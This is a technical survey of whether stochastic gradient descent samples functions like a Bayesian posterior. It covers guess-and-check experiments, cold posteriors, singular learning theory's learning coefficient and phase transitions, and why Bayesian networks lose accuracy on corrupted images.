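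Their main argument is that the preference for simple functions has to offset the larger number of complex ones. The number of functions that take $K$ bits to describe grows roughly as $2^K$, so complex functions would dominate any prior that treated all functions equally. If each function's probability falls as $2^{-K}$, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity gets a similar total probability. The data can then determine which level is favored. With a weaker preference, complex functions would still dominate.

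Wilson's argument that deep learning is not mysterious depends even less on how SGD behaves. A learner can use a very flexible set of functions and still prefer the simple ones among those that fit the data. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias and shows that simple linear models can reproduce several supposedly strange behaviors of neural networks, including generalizing well after fitting noisy data perfectly. This makes it less surprising that a large network can generalize. But the preference could come from the prior, the optimizer or both, so we can't conclude from this argument whether SGD samples from a posterior.

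### Fitting the data without gradient descent

The most direct test of the volume hypothesis is to remove the optimizer. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni et al., 2023) does this with "guess and check", which repeatedly draws all the weights at random until a network fits the whole training set. The experiments used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, on two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10.

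The method works only with tiny training sets, here 2 to 32 images. Coin flips would match all 32 labels about once in 4 billion attempts. LeNet could fit the training images and still get all 10,000 test images wrong, so fitting them didn't guarantee good generalization. Yet the randomly drawn networks did about as well on the test set as SGD-trained networks with a similar training loss.

The result depends on comparing networks at equal loss. In the slides of a talk about the paper, Chiang and colleagues note that SGD would otherwise do much better, because most networks found by guess and check have a higher loss. They had to rescale the weights before computing the loss, since multiplying a ReLU network's weights by a constant can lower the loss without changing any predicted class. For larger training sets they used other gradient-free methods, which also generalized about as well as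 SGD. Those methods search near the best weights so far instead of sampling the whole space, and Chiang and colleagues acknowledge in the slides that the results don't directly support the volume hypothesis.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a problem with how the comparison ran SGD. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. With weights this large, the loss is low and the gradients are tiny by the time a network fits the training images, so training nearly stops. Peleg and Hein repeated the test with 2,000 networks per method, trained on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% on the test set and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With standard He scaling, SGD rose to 96.3%, while guess and check stayed about the same because rescaling a layer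 doesn't change the network's predicted classes.

That is a difference between about 17 errors per 100 images and fewer than 4. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check, and it improved almost every network even though they all already fitted the 16 training images. Peleg and Hein conclude that the best functions fill only a small part of the zero-error region and that SGD is biased toward them. That seems right, at least for these training sets.

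They then varied the networks' width and depth. Greater width improved SGD but hardly changed guess and check, or even the probability that a random network fits the data. Greater depth made guess and check worse and either hurt SGD or left it about the same. They attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, but stress that depth may well help with more data.

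Mingard and colleagues' MNIST results don't necessarily conflict with these findings. They used 10,000 training images instead of 16, and found that SGD and the Gaussian process agreed more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. With 16 images, a vast range of functions still fits the data, and the optimizer has much more influence over which one is learned. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) likewise reports that the volume hypothesis can fail when data are scarce.

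### Proofs about random networks that fit

Nobody can run guess and check on a large training set, but Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that it can generalize. They consider a ReLU network with $D$ layers of $W$ units, whose weights we draw uniformly from all the settings that fit $n$ training examples. Suppose a much smaller network, with $d$ layers of $w$ units, matches the true function. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error of the random large network is then at most about

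$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n}.$$

The proof embeds the small network in the large one. If the large network has 100 units per layer and the small one has 10, then ten units in each layer of the large network copy the small one, and strongly negative biases keep the other 90 at zero. Of the 10,000 weights between one layer and the next, 9,000 multiply the output of a unit held at zero, so they can take any value without changing the network's output. Only the other 1,000 need to stay within narrow ranges, so an enormous number of weight settings reproduce the small network.

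The volume of badly generalizing networks that fit the data shrinks quickly as examples are added. A network that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 10,000 random examples with probability $0.9^{10{,}000}$, or about $10^{-458}$. With enough examples, the copies of the small network therefore take up more volume than all the bad networks that still fit.

This is the clearest demonstration that generalization doesn't require a clever optimizer, but the guarantee is loose. If the large network has 10 layers and the small one has 3, the numerator is $10\times3\times100\times10=30{,}000$, so the bound is informative only with far more than 30,000 examples. The bound also gets weaker as the network gets wider, whereas real networks often improve with width. Madhow and Wang describe their random learner as unrealistic and study it to isolate the architecture's contribution.

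In other settings, guess and check is provably worse than gradient descent. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorization, a simplified neural network formed by multiplying weight matrices. In this model, guess and check generalizes worse as the network gets wider and better as it gets deeper. Peleg and Hein saw the opposite effect of depth with tiny image datasets, so how much architecture and optimizer each contribute to generalization seems to depend on the task. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) also describes the recent experiments as seemingly contradictory.

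### Infinite width and easy tasks

The strongest evidence that SGD matches a posterior on a large training set depends on the Gaussian-process approximation. Peleg and Hein object that this approximation requires infinite width and so does not apply to practical networks. In the standard infinite-width limit, the architecture determines how similar any two images are to the network, and training does not change this. A finite network can change it by learning features. For example, a unit that learns to respond to a particular shape can make images of the same class more alike in the network's later layers.

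The objection is too strong as a criticism of the MNIST result, because the SGD-trained networks were finite and still matched the approximation. But the match also suggests that learned features made little difference to the predictions on this task. It doesn't show whether SGD would match a finite network's posterior on a task where learned features matter a lot.

Approximating training in the same limit doesn't work perfectly either. Mingard and colleagues compared SGD with the neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent with infinitely small steps on an infinitely wide network. The kernel's average test error was 1.69%, between those of SGD and the Gaussian process, but it missed functions that accounted for about a third of the SGD runs. Methods with similar test errors can therefore differ considerably in which functions they find.

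The tasks also had to be easy, because counting functions works only if the same function appears repeatedly. Doubling the test set roughly squares the number of runs required. Mingard and colleagues say the optimizer's bias may be larger on tasks with higher error. They did not count functions on CIFAR-10, the dataset used in most of the cold posterior experiments.

The HMC study by Izmailov and colleagues offers some indirect evidence on CIFAR-10, without assuming infinite width. Their deep ensemble chose the same class as HMC almost as often as separate HMC chains agreed with one another. Ordinary training and posterior sampling therefore gave similar average predictions, but they could still find individual functions at quite different rates.

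### Which posterior SGD could be sampling

Wenzel and colleagues sampled a posterior with the ordinary softmax likelihood, which penalizes a network for misclassifying a training example but doesn't rule the network out. Guess and check draws networks from the prior and keeps only those with no training errors. Mingard and colleagues approximated the resulting distribution in their cross-entropy experiments. The distribution of networks that SGD produces depends on the training procedure and need not match any posterior.

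A regression with two weights shows how these distributions can be related. The output is $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$, each weight has a Gaussian prior with variance 1, and we assume a noise variance of 1. The only training example has input (1, 1) and label 2, so it constrains only the sum of the weights. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so it moves the sum to 2 and leaves the difference at its random starting value.

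| Distribution | Sum of weights: mean (variance) | Difference: mean (variance) |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior at T = 1 | 1.33 (0.67) | 0 (2) |
| Full tempering, T → 0 | 1.33 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Likelihood tempering, T → 0 | 2 (0) | 0 (2) |
| Prior restricted to exact fits | 2 (0) | 0 (2) |
| Gradient descent from a random draw of the prior | 2 (0) | 0 (2) |

The last three rows are identical. Here, gradient descent is an exact Bayesian sampler, but it samples the coldest likelihood-tempered posterior, not the one at T = 1. Mingard and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Matthews and colleagues of a more general version of this result for linear regression. Full tempering, unlike likelihood tempering, ends at the single MAP estimate.

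For classification, Mingard and colleagues describe the 0–1 likelihood as a "low temperature" version of cross-entropy. This is accurate for training errors, because a cold posterior gives very little weight to networks that misclassify training examples and the restricted prior gives them none. At T = 1, a posterior can give substantial weight to networks that misclassify many training examples, as it did in Marek and colleagues' experiments with data augmentation.

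But in how it treats confidence, the restricted prior is further from a cold posterior than the T = 1 posterior is. Suppose network A gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 on every training photo, network B gives it 0.95, and both have the same prior probability. The restricted prior gives them equal weight because neither makes a mistake. The T = 1 posterior favors B by a factor of 1.6 per photo, and likelihood tempering at T = 1/10 favors B by a factor of 99 per photo.

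The likelihood approaches the 0–1 likelihood as we multiply a network's logits by larger and larger constants before applying the softmax. The sharpened likelihood that Kapoor and colleagues tried could not match ordinary tempering by itself, so we can't assume that the restricted prior would predict as well as a cold posterior.

SGD on cross-entropy seems closer to a cold posterior on both counts. It can keep raising a network's confidence after the network fits every label, and in Peleg and Hein's experiments it found networks whose class boundaries lay further from the data than those of random networks. Madhow and Wang also extend their guarantee to a distribution over networks that make no training errors, weighted toward those with low cross-entropy. This distribution may model trained networks better than the restricted prior does.

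Even so, SGD need not match the zero-temperature limit of any posterior. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains that the result depends on whether we take the limit of infinite time or zero noise first. If we let a noisy sampler run forever and then reduce the noise to zero, the sampler visits every region in proportion to its probability. If we remove the noise first, each run stays in the basin where it started. Suppose two equally deep basins hold 90% and 10% of the posterior probability, but half of all starting points lead to each. The sampler will end up with a 90/10 split between the basins, and noiseless gradient descent with a 50/50 split.

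### What the cold posterior effect implies for SGD

The cold posterior effect concerns averages over the softmax posterior at different temperatures. The evidence that SGD resembles Bayesian sampling comes from other distributions, which favor fitting the labels more strongly than that posterior does at T = 1. The effect is therefore evidence mainly against the claim that the Bayes posterior predicts well, and much less against the claim that SGD samples functions roughly in proportion to some posterior probability. This is an inference from how the distributions are defined, since neither Mingard and colleagues nor Peleg and Hein compared SGD with posteriors at a range of temperatures.

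For the same reason, neither claim supports the other. A close match between SGD and the restricted prior is not evidence that the standard Bayes posterior predicts well, and good predictions from HMC at T = 1 would not show that SGD samples from that posterior.

The cold posterior effect would be stronger evidence against the volume hypothesis if the prior causes it. Restricting a bad prior to the functions that fit the training data leaves its preferences among them unchanged. Augmentation and overestimated label noise make the softmax likelihood too weak, but that isn't evidence about how much of weight space the good functions fill. In the two-cluster problem of Noci and colleagues, the T = 1 average had an overly complicated boundary when there were only 32 points, and in Peleg and Hein's experiments random networks that fitted 16 images did far worse than networks trained with SGD.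 Both results suggest that the prior's preference for good functions is not strong enough when data are scarce. Whether it is strong enough for ordinary finite networks with thousands of examples remains hard to check, because the compute needed for guess and check grows exponentially with the size of the training set.

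## Singular learning theory's account of which solutions are favored

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, starts from a weight setting that already fits the data, whereas guess and check searches for one. It describes how quickly the surrounding volume of good solutions shrinks as we require a closer fit. Researchers can estimate this rate from a single trained network. The theorems are about Bayesian posteriors, though, so applying them to ordinary training requires assuming that SGD picks solutions roughly as a posterior sampler would.

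### How fast the volume shrinks

In a neural network, many weight settings compute the same function. Statisticians call such models singular. Classical statistics assumes that every weight setting gives a different function, so the best setting is a single point and the loss rises around it in every direction.

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) compares two small cases. In the first, a single weight $w$ has loss $w^2$. The values of $w$ with loss at most $\epsilon$ form an interval of length $2\sqrt\epsilon$, so making $\epsilon$ 100 times smaller makes the interval 10 times shorter.

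In the second, two weights between −1 and 1 have loss $a^2b^2$. This is the loss of a tiny network that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, when the right answer is always zero. Either weight can be zero, so the best settings form a cross. The settings with loss below $\epsilon = 0.0001$ cover an area of about 0.22. For a bowl with loss $a^2+b^2$, where the best setting is a single point, they cover only about 0.0003.

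In general, for small $\epsilon$, the prior volume of the settings within $\epsilon$ of the best loss is approximately

$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log\tfrac1\epsilon\big)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, which is unrelated to the $\lambda$ that stood for $1/T$ in earlier formulas. If we ignore the multiplicity $m$, which has a much weaker influence, halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the volume by $2^{-\lambda}$, so a solution with a small $\lambda$ has more volume around it.

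A bowl in $d$ dimensions has $\lambda=d/2$, with each weight contributing 1/2. A weight that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing, and if the loss rises as $w^4$ in a weight, that weight contributes 1/4. Steepness doesn't matter, so $5w^2$ and $500w^2$ both give $\lambda=1/2$. The cross also has $\lambda=1/2$, although it has two weights.

### The free energy of a region

The posterior probability of a region of weight space depends on both its fit and its volume. Let $L$ be the lowest average loss (negative log likelihood) per example in the region. Settings whose loss exceeds $L$ by much more than $1/n$ contribute little, because $n$ examples multiply the difference. The region's total contribution is therefore roughly $e^{-nL}$ times the volume within $1/n$ of the best loss, which is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$. Taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy:

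$$F\approx nL+\lambda\log n.$$

The region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior probability. Watanabe's full formula also contains a term in $\log\log n$ and terms that stay bounded as $n$ grows, including one for the prior density at the solution.

Suppose region A has a loss of 0.010 and $\lambda=100$, while region B has a loss of 0.012 and $\lambda=20$. A fits the data better, but B's lower $\lambda$ means it has a larger volume of parameters with loss close to its minimum.

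| Examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,021 | 304 | B |
| 100,000 | 2,151 | 1,430 | B |
| 527,000 | 6,588 | 6,588 | Tie |
| 1,000,000 | 11,382 | 12,276 | A |

The posterior favors B until about $n = 527{,}000$, where $0.002n = 80\log n$. Between $n = 522{,}000$ and $n = 532{,}000$, the odds go from about 10,000 to 1 for B to about 10,000 to 1 for A. Researchers call this abrupt switch a Bayesian phase transition.

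Likelihood tempering changes the forecast, because it has the same effect on this calculation as replacing $n$ with $n/T$:

$$F_T\approx \frac{n}{T}L+\lambda\log\frac{n}{T}.$$

The tie now comes at $n/T = 527{,}000$, which at $T = 0.1$ is about 52,700 examples, a tenth of the original number. With 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, the posterior favors B at $T = 1$ and A at $T = 0.01$. Using free energy to forecast which solution a network will learn therefore requires first deciding which temperature training resembles. As $T$ approaches 0, the posterior always favors the better-fitting region, and $\lambda$ matters only between regions that fit equally well.

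The bounded terms can matter too. In a network with a million weights of typical size 1 and a standard Gaussian prior, if the squared weights in A add up to 1% more than those in B, the prior adds 5,000 more to A's free energy than to B's. That is almost five times what the $\lambda$ terms contribute at the tie, and it would move the switch at T = 1 from 527,000 examples to about 3.1 million. Full tempering also multiplies this prior term by $1/T$, so forecasts can differ between the two kinds of tempering.

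### Prediction error and the cold posterior effect

The same coefficient also determines how well the Bayesian average predicts. Watanabe proved that if the model can represent the true distribution exactly, the expected excess loss of the T = 1 average on new data is about $\lambda/n$ for large $n$. The classical formula has $d/2$ in place of $\lambda$. With a million weights and 100,000 examples, the classical formula gives an excess loss of 5, which is worse than guessing uniformly among ten classes. If $\lambda$ were 1,000, the excess loss would be 0.01. A huge network can therefore generalize well, provided its $\lambda$ is small for the function that generated the data.

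Watanabe's theory also covers other temperatures, as Ng, van der Heide and colleagues (2024), in *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning*, point out. The excess loss over the best single weight setting is then about

$$\frac{T\lambda+(1-T)\,\nu(T)}{n},$$

where $\nu$, the singular fluctuation, reflects how much the sampled networks differ in the probabilities they give to the training data. Below T = 1 the numerator is a weighted average of $\lambda$ and $\nu(T)$, so a cold posterior beats the Bayes posterior exactly when $\nu(T)$ is smaller than $\lambda$. In a correctly specified classical model both equal $d/2$, and temperature makes no difference at this level of precision.

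Nobody knows how $\nu$ depends on temperature for neural networks. We can therefore use the theory to state the cold posterior effect as a condition on two numbers, but we can't yet predict whether the condition holds. The prior also drops out of the formula because its influence fades as $n$ grows, so the formula is poorly suited to testing whether a bad prior causes the effect on small datasets.

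### Estimating λ from a trained network

Researchers usually estimate $\lambda$ by running a sampler close to a trained network. The sampler is the simplest form of SG-MCMC with an added penalty for moving away from the trained weights $w^*$. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{n}{T}\Big(\text{average loss of the samples}-\text{loss at }w^*\Big).$$

In a bowl, each independent direction adds $T/(2n)$ to the average loss, so multiplying by $n/T$ recovers 1/2 per direction. Flatter directions add less.

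The standard temperature for this is $T=\log n$, or about 14 for a million examples. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, found a much higher temperature useful. For their language models, they set $n/T$ to $100/\log 100$, or about 22, where 100 is the batch size. With a million examples, $T$ would be about 46,000.

In theory, $\lambda$ is the same at every temperature, but an estimate of it describes the landscape only at the scale the sampler explores. Suppose the loss near a solution is $w^4+0.0001w^2$. Very close to the minimum, the second term dominates, so the true $\lambda$ is 1/2. A hot sampler spends nearly all its time farther out, where the first term dominates, so its estimate will be near 1/4. Researchers measure $\lambda$ far above T = 1, but Bayesian image classifiers often predict best far below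 it, and SGD seems closer to a cold posterior.

The estimates have other known problems. The theory defines $\lambda$ only at a local minimum of the loss, but Hoogland and colleagues applied the estimator throughout training. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) reports negative estimates for some solutions in a smaller experiment. The true coefficient cannot be negative, though the estimates still ranked the solutions correctly.

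### A phase transition in a toy model

Chen and colleagues also ran the cleanest test of the free energy formula. They used a network with 18 parameters that compresses six input features into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct all six from them. Only one feature is active at a time. The network represents each feature as an arrow in the plane, and its good solutions arrange some or all of the arrows into a regular polygon.

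The researchers could calculate the loss and $\lambda$ exactly for the two most important solutions. The pentagon, which represents five of the six features, has a loss of 0.06874 and $\lambda=7$. The hexagon has a lower loss, 0.04819, but a higher $\lambda$, 8.5, because it fixes three parameters that the pentagon leaves free. With the prior term included, the formula predicts a switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at 601 examples.

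They then sampled the posterior at T = 1 with a version of HMC, using ten random datasets for each sample size. The switch appeared between 600 and 700 examples, as predicted. The prior term mattered even in this tiny model, since without it the formula would have put the switch at about 445 examples. The researchers advise against reading much into the comparison below 400 examples, where they had trouble classifying the samples and the formula may not apply.

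Next they trained the same network with SGD on 1,000 examples, starting near a square arrangement so that it would pass through several solutions. The loss plateaued at levels matching the known polygons and then dropped suddenly, and the estimated $\lambda$ rose at each drop. Chen and colleagues propose that every such jump during training corresponds to a Bayesian phase transition between the same two solutions at some sample size. They found support for this in most of the jumps they saw, but the evidence was inconclusive for two.

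The converse fails in their results. At 1,000 examples, the free energy formula favors the hexagon over the pentagon by about 1,700 to 1, yet they never saw SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon. They suggest that the two regions may be far apart or have a high barrier between them. In this model, the theory predicted the posterior well but not where SGD would stop.

### Stages in the training of transformers

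Hoogland and colleagues looked for similar transitions in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and estimated $\lambda$ at many points during training. Wherever the curve of estimates leveled off, they marked the boundary of a stage. They then looked for changes in the model during each stage:

| Training steps | Change in the language model |
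|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the current one alone |
| 900 to 6,500 | Uses token positions and learns common short phrases |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Forms components that look back at the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Completes a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

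They did the same with a transformer of about 50,000 parameters that learned to solve small regression problems from examples in its input. At first, its predictions did not depend on the examples. Between about step 1,000 and step 40,000, it learned to use them. Later, it got worse on unusually large inputs while many of its weights collapsed to zero. Both models went through similar stages when trained again with different random seeds.

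These results show that $\lambda$ can reveal changes inside a network without anyone knowing in advance what to look for. They are weaker evidence for the Bayesian account, because the theory describes what happens as the number of examples grows, while the experiment followed training steps. The researchers also looked for an interpretation of each stage after finding its boundaries, and they leave establishing a causal link to future work.

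Some of the stages don't fit the usual Bayesian account, in which the posterior moves to solutions with lower loss and higher $\lambda$. The estimated $\lambda$ fell in the third stage of the language model and during the weight collapse in the regression model. Lowering $\lambda$ at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues call a full explanation of these stages an open problem.

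*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the same idea to grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. It treats grokking as competition between two solutions with similar training loss but different $\lambda$. It derives exact formulas for $\lambda$ in a simple type of network and finds that estimates of $\lambda$ track the onset of generalization. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the free energy account to reinforcement learning.

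### Steering which rule a network learns

A harder test is to use $\lambda$ to change what a network learns. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) did this with small transformers that classify sequences of parentheses, a task that Li and colleagues introduced in 2025. The training data fit two rules equally well. The Nested rule accepts a sequence only if the parentheses match up properly, and the Equal-Count rule accepts any sequence with as many opening as closing parentheses. The rules disagree on sequences like "))((", which are absent from the training data, so a trained network's answers on those sequences show which rule it follows.

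If both rules fit perfectly, the posterior should prefer the one with the lower $\lambda$. Wang and Murfet estimated how giving more weight to each training sequence would change $\lambda$ for networks that followed each rule. They then made two new training sets, one with extra sequences chosen to raise $\lambda$ for Nested and one with extra sequences chosen to raise it for Equal-Count. Both rules reject all the added sequences. The researchers trained 100 new networks on each dataset:

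| Training set | Intended effect | Average accuracy on the revealing sequences (1 = Nested, 0 = Equal-Count) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| "Almost nested" sequences added | Fewer Nested networks | 0.004 |
| "Almost equal" sequences added | More Nested networks | 0.497 |

Both interventions worked in the intended direction, and the first eliminated the Nested solution. This is the best evidence so far that $\lambda$ helps forecast ordinary training, because the researchers derived the intervention from the theory and tested it on newly trained networks.

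One intermediate prediction failed. The "almost equal" sequences lowered $\lambda$ for both rules instead of raising it for Equal-Count, but they lowered it more for Nested, so the gap still moved in the intended direction. Wang and Murfet suggest that their method, which assumes very small changes to the data, may not work for larger ones.

The results might also be explained without a posterior, since sequences that make a rule harder to fit could steer gradient descent away from it directly, whatever the volumes are. The original networks were split between the two rules, which is surprising if SGD samples from the posterior. With equal loss, a difference of 2 in $\lambda$ would give odds of about 100 million to 1 at 10,000 examples, ignoring bounded terms. Cooling the likelihood would make these odds more extreme. A lasting split suggests that either the two coefficients are nearly equal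 or the random starting weights matter more than the posterior odds. Wang and Murfet describe the match between SGD and the posterior as a hypothesis and count their results as evidence for it.

A second experiment changed the weight of training tokens that exercise the copying circuit in the small language model. Ignoring those tokens almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming, and giving them two or four times the weight made it form sooner. This is weaker support, since nearly any theory of learning would predict it.

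### Skalse's criticism and Murfet's reply

Joar Skalse, a co-author of *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, argues that singular learning theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalize. A small $\lambda$ means that many nearby weight settings give almost the same function. It doesn't mean that the function is simple, and one can build a learner in which the more complicated functions have the smaller $\lambda$. Skalse did this with polynomials and 15 weights, but a single weight is enough. Let

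$$f(x)=x^2+w^3(1-x^2).$$

At $w=0$ this is the curve $x^2$, and at $w=1$ it is the constant 1. Both pass through the point (1, 1). For $x$ between −1 and 1, every $w$ from −0.1 to 0.1 gives a function within 0.001 of the curve, but the range of $w$ that gives functions this close to the constant is about 300 times narrower. The curve has $\lambda=1/6$ and the constant has $\lambda=1/2$. A Bayesian learner with a flat prior on $w$ would therefore favor the curve after seeing only the point (1, 1), though most people would guess the constant.

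The solutions a learner favors depend on its prior and on how its weights map to functions. Watanabe's theorems hold for almost any choice of either, so Skalse concludes that they can't explain why neural networks in particular do well. The theorems also describe the limit of abundant data, where classical theory already explains generalization. The puzzle is why networks do well with comparatively few examples. Skalse prefers the explanation from Valle Pérez, Mingard and their colleagues, which relies on the fact that random weights tend to give simple functions. Unlike many critics, Skalse does not object to treating SGD as approximately Bayesian.

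Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who co-wrote the toy-model, transformer and parentheses studies, accepted most of this. He replied that $\lambda$ measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct weight setting within a particular model, and agreed that this can differ from how simple the function itself is. He also separated two questions. The first is how a model with far more weights than examples can generalize at all. He thinks the theory comes close to answering this, apart from open questions about finite data, technical assumptions and the difference between SGD and the posterior. The second is why real neural networks do generalize on real data, and he agreed that the theory is far from answering it.

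He still sees progress on the second part, because the theory reduces it to asking why networks have low loss, low $\lambda$ and low singular fluctuation on natural data. He also conceded that some introductions to the theory had led readers to think it had settled more than it has. In a later discussion, he said that the theory does not explain why SGD generalizes in large networks. He expects the posterior probabilities of different regions to govern much of what SGD does, but leaves that for future work. Levine likewise describes it as a central open question whether the theory's geometry predicts the solutions gradient descent finds.

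Murfet answered the objection that the theory only covers unlimited data by saying that physicists and statisticians routinely use such approximations at finite sizes and check by experiment whether they hold. The toy model is a good example, since the theory predicted a switch at 601 examples and experiments found it between 600 and 700. But that network had more than 30 examples per parameter at the switch, while large networks often have fewer examples than parameters. The bounded terms that the simple formula leaves out could then easily be larger than the ones it keeps.

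Skalse's objection is right about the theorems but applies less to measurements. An estimate of $\lambda$ from a trained network already reflects how that network's weights map to functions, which is why it could help steer the parentheses classifiers. But such an estimate requires a trained example of each candidate solution. Wang and Murfet could compare the Nested and Equal-Count rules because they already had networks that followed each rule. Their method would not have revealed a third rule that none of those networks had learned.

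## Bayesian predictions outside the training distribution

A weight that has no effect on the training loss adds nothing to a solution's $\lambda$, but it can still affect the output for an input unlike any in the training set. Under Bayes' rule such a weight keeps its prior distribution, whereas ordinary training usually leaves it near zero. The two methods can therefore make different predictions on unusual inputs even if they agree on inputs like the training data.

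### HMC on corrupted pictures

The HMC networks in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* beat a single SGD network by six points on ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures. The researchers also tested them on 16 kinds of corruption from CIFAR-10-C, which applies corruptions such as noise, blur and fog to the same pictures at five intensities. The last column averages over all kinds and intensities.

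| Method | Ordinary test pictures | Corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| HMC, T = 1 | 89.64% | 70.91% |
| Single SGD network | 83.44% | 71.04% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.49% | 76.99% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.45% | 75.40% |
| Basic SG-MCMC | 89.32% | 78.80% |

HMC lost almost 19 points, while the other methods lost between 10 and 13. HMC only tied with SGD on average, and it did worse at high intensities. With the strongest pixelation, which makes a picture blocky but still recognizable, HMC scored 44% and SGD 69%.

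The comparison between HMC and SGD is somewhat uncertain, because when Wang and Aitchison (2022) retrained the SGD networks with the original code and five random seeds in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, the networks were less accurate than in the original plot. The comparison with ensembles is more certain, since they found HMC worse than ensembles at every corruption intensity.

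Although HMC had poor accuracy on corrupted images, its uncertainty was still good for detecting unfamiliar ones. In the HMC study, when a CIFAR-10 picture was randomly paired with a house number from SVHN, HMC assigned higher confidence to the CIFAR-10 picture in 88% of pairs, compared with 85% for the ensemble.

Cooling helped in a smaller experiment, in which the researchers trained a fully connected network on MNIST and added Gaussian noise to the test digits. At a noise level where SGD scored nearly 60%, individual networks sampled at T = 1 scored about 20%. Averaging their predictions did not close the gap, but sampling at T = 0.001 did. The researchers suggested that cooling would also help on CIFAR-10-C but did not test it.

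Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, tested tempering on corrupted images with a small convolutional network. Full tempering at T = 0.01 improved accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images but gave only a marginal gain across all corruptions, and it significantly reduced accuracy on uncorrupted images. On MNIST, it helped with some kinds of noise but hurt performance under brightness changes and added stripes. This benefit is narrower than the original cold posterior effect.

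### Weights that keep their prior

Izmailov and colleagues explain the poor robustness with the example of dead pixels. The pixels near the edge of an MNIST picture are black, with value 0, in every training example. In a fully connected network, each of these pixels has a weight $w$ leading to each unit in the first layer. Since the network always multiplies $w$ by 0 during training, the likelihood doesn't depend on it. Writing $\theta'$ for all the other weights, and assuming that the prior treats $w$ as independent of them, we get

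$$p(w,\theta'\mid\mathcal D)\propto\big[p(\mathcal D\mid\theta')\,p(\theta')\big]\times p(w).$$

The posterior for $w$ therefore equals its prior, no matter how many digits are in the training set. The MAP estimate of $w$ is the mode of the prior, which is 0 for the usual Gaussian.

Suppose there are 100 such pixels, each weight has prior variance 0.2 (the value HMC used on CIFAR-10), and a corruption raises every dead pixel to 0.5. Each pixel then adds a random amount with variance $0.5^2\times0.2=0.05$ to a first-layer unit's weighted sum. Together they add a variance of 5, which is a standard deviation of about 2.2.

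Full tempering at T = 0.1 reduces the prior variance to 0.02 and the added variance to 0.5. Likelihood tempering leaves the added variance at 5 at any temperature, because it doesn't change the prior and the data contain no information about these weights.

In a linear model, the random contributions would cancel in the average prediction, since their mean is zero, and only the uncertainty would grow. Izmailov and colleagues prove that this is why Bayesian linear regression keeps its accuracy under such shifts. A ReLU unit replaces negative sums with zero, so the positive contributions no longer cancel the negative ones. Consider a unit whose sum is −1 on the clean picture, so that its output is 0:

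| Method | Variance added by the dead pixels | Average output of the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes posterior, T = 1 | 5 | 0.48 |
| Likelihood tempering, T = 0.1 | 5 | 0.48 |
| Full tempering, T = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| MAP estimate | 0 | 0 |

Every first-layer unit receives this kind of disturbance, and the later layers have never had to process the resulting signals.

A narrower prior at T = 1 would also reduce the added variance, but changing the prior's scale did not close the gap on noisy MNIST in the HMC study. One likely reason is that a single Gaussian variance applies to every weight, including those that must be large to fit the data. Full tempering narrows the prior but also strengthens the likelihood, so the data can still keep the useful weights large.

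### From dead pixels to other dependencies

CIFAR-10 pictures don't have a black border, so dead pixels can't explain the results there. But the same argument applies to any weighted sum of the inputs that stays constant across the training set. If two neighboring pixels always have equal values, the training data constrain only the sum of their weights. The difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution, and it affects the predictions when noise makes the pixels unequal.

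In a convolutional network, the relevant dependencies are those within the patches that a filter covers, which helps explain why some corruptions do more damage than others. Shifting a digit sideways produces much the same patches in new places, and Bayesian convolutional networks performed well on shifted digits. Independent noise on each pixel, however, breaks the dependencies within every patch.

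Izmailov and colleagues tested the mechanism by finding the directions in which MNIST images vary most and least. Along the low-variance directions, the sampled first-layer weights almost exactly followed their prior distribution, while the MAP weights were close to zero. The researchers then added noise to the test images along the 50 lowest-variance directions, and the Bayesian average lost much more accuracy than the MAP estimate. With noise along the 50 highest-variance directions, the two were about equally robust. This is strong evidence for the mechanism in small networks, because robustness differed only along the low-variance directions, as the theory predicted.

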